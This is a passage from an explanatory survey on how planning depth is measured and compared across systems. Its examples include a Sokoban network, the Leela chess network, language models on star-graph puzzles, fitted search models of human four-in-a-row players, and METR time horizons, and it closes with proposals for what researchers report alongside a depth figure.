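Within one task, model size and computation can still help explain why one network plans further than another, as with DRC(1,1) and DRC(3,3), or why the larger Qwen-3 models prepare for a coming word more often. But this requires experiments that vary one property and keep the task fixed. Dividing the number of steps by the number of layers assumes that the two are proportional, which the star-graph experiments contradict.

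### More time to think

Researchers can vary the Sokoban network's computing time without changing its size. They show it the same board several times before letting it move, and each time its nine layers run again and can improve the stored plan. They call each repetition a thinking step. The version of Leela in the chess studies has no memory, so it would produce the same answer each time.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra thinking steps, or 54 more layers, raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. Beyond 16 steps, the rate dropped slightly. Extra steps helped more on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the six extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them. The extra steps apparently let it detect that this would get in the way of another box.

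Extra thinking time improves the network's results only modestly, and it doesn't help on every level. The researchers found one level that the network solved with up to 16 thinking steps but not with 32 or more, and another that it solved only with 128. Any depth figure for this network should therefore come with the number of thinking steps it had.

The researchers report no correlation between thinking time and the number of positions that the search program A\* examined, though in the caption to their plot they mention a weak one at one end. This makes it harder to adjust for difficulty. The number of positions measures how hard a level is for A\* in particular, which estimated the remaining distance by adding up each box's distance from its nearest target, ignoring obstacles. Thinking time was more closely related to the length of the best solution, which would make sense if the network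 mainly extends routes and seldom has to compare many alternatives.

Extra time also gives a more direct estimate of how much planning a layer does. On hard levels, the number of squares with a predicted action grew by 2.03 per step while the network walked in circles, and by 1.37 per step at matching times in other games. Since each step runs nine layers, this is only about 0.15 to 0.23 squares per layer, far from the 5.6 steps per layer in the table. (Squares in the plan and steps of the game are different units, but the gap also reflects how much of the plan already exists by then.)

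A language model does more computation when it writes more tokens, because it runs all its layers again for each one. Xu and colleagues' small transformer solved star graphs with up to five arms of 20 edges each when it wrote out its path. Writing the 20 nodes takes 20 passes through eight layers, or 160 layers in total, compared with eight for an immediate answer. The extra computation accounts for only part of the increase from 3 edges to 20, because the training also showed the model every step of the path.

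### Which recent models have a figure

None of the figures compared here describes the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model is GPT-5.4, in a version from March 2026, and its figure of seven edges is based on how many answers it got right, not on its activations. The language models for which there is evidence from internals are older, such as Llama-2-7B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the open Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models.

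Xu and colleagues argue that the depth limit is unlikely to disappear suddenly in the most capable models, partly because GPT-5.4 without examples reached only one edge further than GPT-4o. But with three examples in the prompt, GPT-4o reached four edges by their test and GPT-5.4 reached seven. That three-edge gain makes it risky to assume that a later model would still stop at seven.

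## Proposals for measuring different systems on one scale

A common scale would need a different way of counting or testing, because dividing a depth by a network's layers or parameters doesn't convert Sokoban steps into chess plies. Researchers have developed several methods that could help, though mostly for other purposes.

### Counting decisions instead of steps

The simplest proposal is to count choices instead of moves. For example, a Sokoban player who walks nine squares to the next box makes nine moves but only one real choice.

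Reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, has a standard way to describe such larger units. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced it in 1999 and called the units options. An option consists of the situations in which it can start, a rule for choosing each action while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, the option "walk to the door" can start anywhere in a room, moves to the next square on the route at each step, and stops at the door. A single action is also an option, one that always stops after one step.

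Sutton, Precup and Singh proposed options to help systems learn and plan over longer periods, and using options to compare planning depths extends their idea. One would choose a set of options for each task, describe the system's plan in those options and count how many it uses. The 50 moves of the invented four-box Sokoban solution would have a depth of 6 with straight pushes as options, or 4 with deliveries. Leela makes four of its seven plies itself, so Sokoban's lead of 50 to 7 would shrink to 6 to 4 with straight pushes and disappear with deliveries.

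With this count, a network no longer scores higher for walking down corridors. The count also fits what psychologists know about people. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which people made a series of two-way choices to move through a graph, gaining or losing points at each step. They ignored unpromising branches and divided the task into subtasks, so counting their individual actions would overstate how many parts their plans had.

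The measured depth depends on which options someone chooses, and the definition doesn't limit how much an option can cover. "Solve the level" is a valid option, and it would give every complete plan a depth of one. Even the choice between straight pushes and deliveries determines whether the Sokoban plan counts as deeper than Leela's or equally deep.

One reply is to base the count on the task, including only situations where at least two actions lead to different results. The player's choice to walk around a box on the left or the right would then usually not count. But finding these situations requires solving the task from every position along the way. Like a count in bits, this count would also leave out the work of tracing a longer arm in a star graph.

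A better proposal is to measure planning depth in the units each network uses internally. Leela may represent "sacrifice, capture, follow-up" as a single pattern, for example, while the Sokoban network seems to extend its routes square by square. Renaming the actions would then not change the ranking. However, researchers would first have to identify these units in each network, which they have only partly done. Even then, one network's unit might not contain as much planning as another's.

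### Depth as a share of what the task requires

Dividing a planning depth by the look-ahead that the task requires removes the unit altogether:

share = depth / required look-ahead.

If a task requires looking 24 moves ahead and a system plans 12, its share of the required depth is 50%. If every two moves are counted as one, the share is 6/12, which is still 50%.

However, a system that plans three plies ahead in three-ply puzzles scores 100%, while one that plans seven plies ahead in ten-ply puzzles scores 70%. The share measures how well a system meets a task's demands, so it can rank systems by how far they plan only if their tasks are about equally demanding. Calculating the share also requires a measure of those demands, and solution length is unsuitable because it includes corridors.

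Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) offer a more careful measure, the effective horizon, in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They wanted to explain why standard training methods succeed in some environments and fail in others. The effective horizon describes how hard an environment is to learn, so using it to scale the planning depth inside a network goes beyond what they propose.

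The definition relies on a simple algorithm, which chooses one action at a time:

1. Try every possible sequence of the next *k* actions.
2. After each sequence, continue with random actions to the end. Do this *m* times and average the scores.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence, then repeat the procedure from the new position.

Let *A* be the number of actions available at each step, and *m*_*k* the smallest *m* with which the algorithm finds a best course of action at least half the time. The effective horizon is

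*H* = min over *k* of (*k* + log_*A* *m*_*k*).

The logarithm converts the number of random continuations into steps of look-ahead. The algorithm needs *A*^*k* × *m* continuations for each decision, so multiplying *m* by *A* requires as many continuations as looking one step further.

A lock with a three-digit code makes a small example. Each digit is one step with ten options, and only the right code earns a point. With *k* = 2, the algorithm tries all 100 pairs of first and second digits and adds *m* random third digits to each. For the right pair, seven random digits have a 52% chance of including the right one, and six have only a 47% chance. Once the algorithm has found the first digit, it can try every combination of the other two. This gives 2 + log₁₀ 7, or about 2.85. Setting *k* to 1 gives the same result, with 70 continuations, and setting it to 3 gives 3. The effective horizon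 is therefore 2.85, almost the full length of the code, because a nearly correct code earns nothing. (This calculation leaves out lucky guesses, which would lower the result slightly.)

The effective horizon is often much shorter than the task. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that it is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway. They tested the effective horizon on 155 environments from video games and grid puzzles. Estimates based on it had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of training that PPO, a common training method, needed to find the best course of action, compared with 0.24 for estimates based on the full length of the task. This is strong evidence that the effective horizon measures how hard an environment is to learn.

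The effective horizon is less suitable for measuring how much look-ahead a network needs. In a star graph, the algorithm can follow each arm to the end to see whether it reaches the target. One continuation per arm is enough, so *H* = 1 + log 1 = 1, whether the arms have three edges or 20. A model that can trace five edges would have a share of 500%. Forced steps don't add to *H* because the algorithm can act them out, while a language model that answers immediately has to work through them internally.

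The effective horizon also depends on how the algorithm continues after its first *k* actions. Laidlaw and colleagues replace the random continuations with those of a trained system to predict how much prior training will help. The required look-ahead then depends on the player as well as the task. For example, a chess player who recognises a lost position at once doesn't have to play it out.

Even a researcher who accepted these conventions couldn't calculate the figure for chess, because the method needs a complete table of an environment's states and the theory covers only environments without chance or an opponent. One Sokoban level with four boxes has at most about 38 million arrangements, which is within the range that Laidlaw and colleagues handled. The proposal could therefore help researchers compare Sokoban levels with each other, but not yet with chess.

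### Finding the search that best matches a system's choices

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, because they can't observe a plan in someone's head. Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that the usual solution is to write a program that plans explicitly and adjust it until it makes the same choices as the person. Psychologists then use the program's search depth as an estimate of the person's.

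Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, did this for a version of four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers' program scores a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row. It builds a tree of possible continuations by repeatedly extending the line that currently looks best for both players and dropping moves that score badly. It also makes random errors and overlooks some features, so that it makes mistakes as people do.

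The researchers fitted the program's settings to each player and defined planning depth as the length of the best line in its tree, counting both players' moves. By this measure, people planned four to six plies ahead. The program predicted 41% of the moves that had not been used to fit it, far more than random guessing would. Its search also partly predicted how long people took to move and which squares they looked at, which makes it more plausible that people were searching in a similar way.

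Thirty players took part in five sessions, and their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on Elo, the chess rating scale. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights.

The absolute depth is less secure than the increase in depth with experience. The program stops searching at random, so it often continues long after its choice has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues let it stop once its choice was unlikely to change, they got lower depths. They can't determine from people's choices how soon this rule should stop the search, but depth increases with experience across a range of settings. The method can therefore rank players who share a stopping rule, but it doesn't establish that any of them plans five plies ahead.

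*Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* (Zheng et al., 2022) has come closest of all the proposals to comparing people and machines directly. It uses a board game to study AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with an explicit search. As AlphaZero trained, it planned further ahead and judged positions better, much as people do. Both changes made it stronger, but depth was not the largest contributor. A strong player can also fail on selected positions. In *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* (Lin et al., 2024), AlphaZero played four-in-a-row well but failed 93% of the puzzles.

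Researchers could extend the method to Leela's network and the Sokoban network by fitting a search program to each one's moves. But the fitted program would have a search depth even if the network did not search. If a network had learned good rules of thumb, a program with a poor scoring rule might need to search several plies ahead to match the network's moves. The program's depth would then compensate for its poor scoring rule and would not correspond to anything in the network.

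The best safeguard is to check whether a program without search predicts choices equally well. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared their program with 22 alternatives, including versions with parts removed, and found that the program needed tree search to predict people's choices. For neural networks, researchers could also check the result against the network's activations.

### Deep lines that language models write but don't use

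A language model that reasons in writing leaves a record of its search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies these records for 14 models playing the same version of four-in-a-row. GPT-5 read 9,696 of their reasoning traces and extracted every line of play the models considered.

The deepest line in a deliberation averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 plies, depending on the model, compared with four to six plies for people playing the same game. But as Chen and colleagues point out, the model figures come from what the models wrote, while the human figure comes from a program fitted to people's choices. A different stopping rule would lower the human figure, and a model may consider moves that it doesn't write down.

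They then tested whether the models used their deeper lines. Suppose a model considers two moves, with these invented scores:

| Move | Score right after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

A player who considers the reply chooses B, while one who looks only at the position after the first move chooses A. Chen and colleagues fitted a program of each kind to the models' choices. The program that ignored the reply predicted those choices better for every model in the analysis. When the two programs disagreed and one was right, the program that ignored the reply was right in 1,236 cases and the other in 512. A third program could give deeper positions any weight from 0 to 1, and the best-fitting weight was close to 0 for every model.

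An experiment on three of the models supports this result. The researchers deleted parts of a model's deliberation and had it choose again. When they deleted the concluding paragraphs and everything about the chosen move, the model changed its move in 32% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced the rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lines as well made almost no further difference.

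This is good evidence that the models could make the same choice without the deeper lines present. It is weaker evidence that those lines never mattered, because the restored paragraphs may already have contained conclusions that the model drew from deeper paragraphs. The short-sighted program also takes some account of the future, since it gives points for three in a row, which matters only because a fourth piece could follow.

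Language models therefore have at least two planning depths in this game, the depth of the lines they write and the depth that seems to decide their moves, which is close to one ply. The written depth is also a poor predictor of how well they play. Models that considered more first moves won more games, but among models that considered the same number, those that wrote deeper lines did no better.

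Fitting the program of van Opheusden and colleagues directly to the language models' moves, and ignoring what the models wrote, would allow a fairer comparison with people. The depths for people and models would then come from the same procedure, with the same stopping rule.

### Giving every system the same puzzles

If all systems solved the same puzzles, their depths could be compared without conversion. Star graphs suit this purpose well because the number of edges and the number of arms can vary separately, and the skill score corrects for guessing. Xu and colleagues designed their tests to compare models of very different sizes, so the tests already serve this purpose for those models. After the same kind of training, GPT-4o reaches five edges and Qwen 2.5-7B reaches three, so GPT-4o has the greater depth on this task.

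The tests can also rule out puzzle size as the cause of a failure. A graph with ten arms of three edges has 31 nodes, and the trained Qwen 2.5-7B solved such graphs perfectly. A graph with two arms of six edges has only 13 nodes, but none of the models trained on such graphs did better than guessing.

Leela's network and the Sokoban network take boards as input, so they can't be tested on graphs without changes. Retraining them on graphs would produce different networks, and the result would also depend heavily on the training, as it did for the small transformer.

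Sokoban might seem a better common test, since language models can read a level as text. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on the simplest possible levels, straight corridors with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, and an answer counts only if it lists exactly the right moves. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning.

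Accuracy fell steadily once a solution took more than about 25 moves. This figure can't be compared directly with the Sokoban network's 50 steps because the two come from very different tests. The 50 comes from a probe and counts moves on crowded levels, including walks between boxes, while the 25 comes from written answers on levels that contain no decisions. On the length of a single route, the Sokoban network might even rank below these models, since it couldn't extend a route beyond 10 to 15 squares on a very large board.

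The 25 probably isn't a limit on planning at all. Monti and colleagues mainly blame counting. If a model makes a mistake with probability *p* at each square, its chance of a perfect answer for a corridor of *n* squares is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a 2% chance of error per square, the chance of finishing without an error is 60% for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. A model could have the right plan, which is to keep pushing, and still fail by miscounting the squares.

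Their second experiment supports this explanation. They had GPT-5-mini describe each level in a formal language and pass the description to a conventional planning program. Accuracy improved only modestly, even though the program did all the planning and a limit on the model's own planning should no longer have mattered. The descriptions were nearly always valid, but many led to solutions with the wrong number of moves.

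The preprint's abstract nevertheless refers to a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the published abstract, Monti and colleagues instead attribute the decline to accumulating errors, which fits their evidence better. Accuracy doesn't fall smoothly for every model. GPT-5-mini's accuracy has an unexplained peak at a length of around 50, possibly because the model had memorised similar levels, so the cut-off at 25 is only approximate.

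Giving two systems the same puzzle therefore doesn't guarantee that the test measures the same thing in both. A test based on answers also measures every other skill needed to produce the answer, such as counting, and it misses plans that a system forms but doesn't follow, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

Researchers could reduce this problem by examining both answers and activations on the same puzzles. For example, they could build Sokoban levels with several long passages, only one of which is open, and test both the Sokoban network and a language model whose activations they can read. For each passage length, they would record whether each system chose the right passage, whether a probe could read that choice from its activations, and whether changing those activations changed the move. This test could rank the two systems, but only for that kind of level and the training they had received.

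### Converting depth into human working time

Human working time can put very different tasks on one scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete tasks and then has AI systems attempt them. A system's 50% time horizon is the human working time for tasks that it completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

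The test can no longer fully measure the newest models. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

METR applies this method to whole tasks and doesn't offer it as a measure of planning depth. To extend it, one could time skilled people on the puzzles used in the depth studies. Suppose they took three minutes to solve a seven-ply chess puzzle and two minutes to plan 50 steps of Sokoban. Each ply would then count as 3/7 of a minute and each step as 2/50 of a minute, so one ply would equal about 10.7 steps. Leela would have the greater depth because this is above the break-even rate of 7.1 steps per ply.

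These times are invented. Anyone could measure real ones, but the result would depend on whom they timed. If a grandmaster solved the chess puzzle in ten seconds and still took two minutes over the Sokoban level, a ply would equal only 0.6 steps and the Sokoban network would be far ahead. METR can reasonably choose people with the relevant professional skills because it wants to know how much human work a system could do. For planning depth, no level of skill is the obvious choice, and an expert may be fast because they recognise a pattern instead of looking ahead.

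Even within one group of people, thinking time is only loosely related to planning depth. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and the estimated depth rose by about 0.04 plies per extra second. Going from 5 to 20 seconds therefore added only about 0.6 plies, and the players didn't play any better.

Time horizons for whole tasks are an even weaker measure of internal look-ahead. A system working on a programming task can write notes, run the program, read the error messages and fix one mistake after another. It could finish five hours of human work this way without planning more than a few steps ahead. A star graph problem, by contrast, may take a person a minute or two with a pencil, but a model that has to answer immediately must work through several dependent steps.

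Results on the two kinds of test have also grown at very different rates. Even after the largest possible correction, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is more than 70 times that of GPT-4. On star graphs, GPT-5.4 reached at most three edges further than GPT-4o in the same kind of test. These comparisons involve different models, so they make it plausible, but don't prove, that time horizons can grow without deeper internal planning.

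### What to report with a depth figure

Since none of these proposals yet covers chess, Sokoban, graphs and verse together, researchers can help most by publishing what a reader would need to compare two figures. At a minimum, this means six items. The table lists them for two depths of seven, one for Leela and one for GPT-5.4 on star graphs with three examples in the prompt:

| Item | Leela: 7 | GPT-5.4: 7 |
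| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | ply, including the present move and the opponent's replies | edge between the centre and the target |
| Threshold | a probe reads the move slightly better than the baseline | answers significantly better than guessing for at least one number of arms |
| Baseline | the same kind of probe on a random network | guessing among the arms |
| Cap | 7, the longest puzzles tested | not reached, since the model failed at 8 |
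| Branching | about 35 legal moves per ply, but one good move at each of the player's turns | 2 to 10 arms, then no further choice |
| Computation | one forward pass through 15 layers | one forward pass, number of layers unpublished |

The two sevens differ on almost every item, so their equality says nothing about which system plans further.

Researchers should define the unit by stating where counting starts and whose actions count. If the task has natural larger units, such as straight pushes in Sokoban, it helps to give the depth in those as well. For the threshold, researchers should state whether the system had to act on its plan or only represent it, and how many cases they tested. If they use a probe, the baselines should include a second probe given only the raw input.

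The cap on measurable depth shows whether a figure is a limit or only a minimum. To describe branching, researchers should give the number of legal options and say which steps involve a real choice. To describe computation, they should count any thinking steps or written tokens as well as layers. For example, the 25 moves reported in SokoBench come from models that could write thousands of tokens before answering, while GPT-5.4 had to name its node immediately.

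Researchers already have most of this information when they write their papers, so reporting it would take little extra work. They could also publish the accuracy and number of cases at every distance, so that readers could apply the same threshold to two studies that used different ones.
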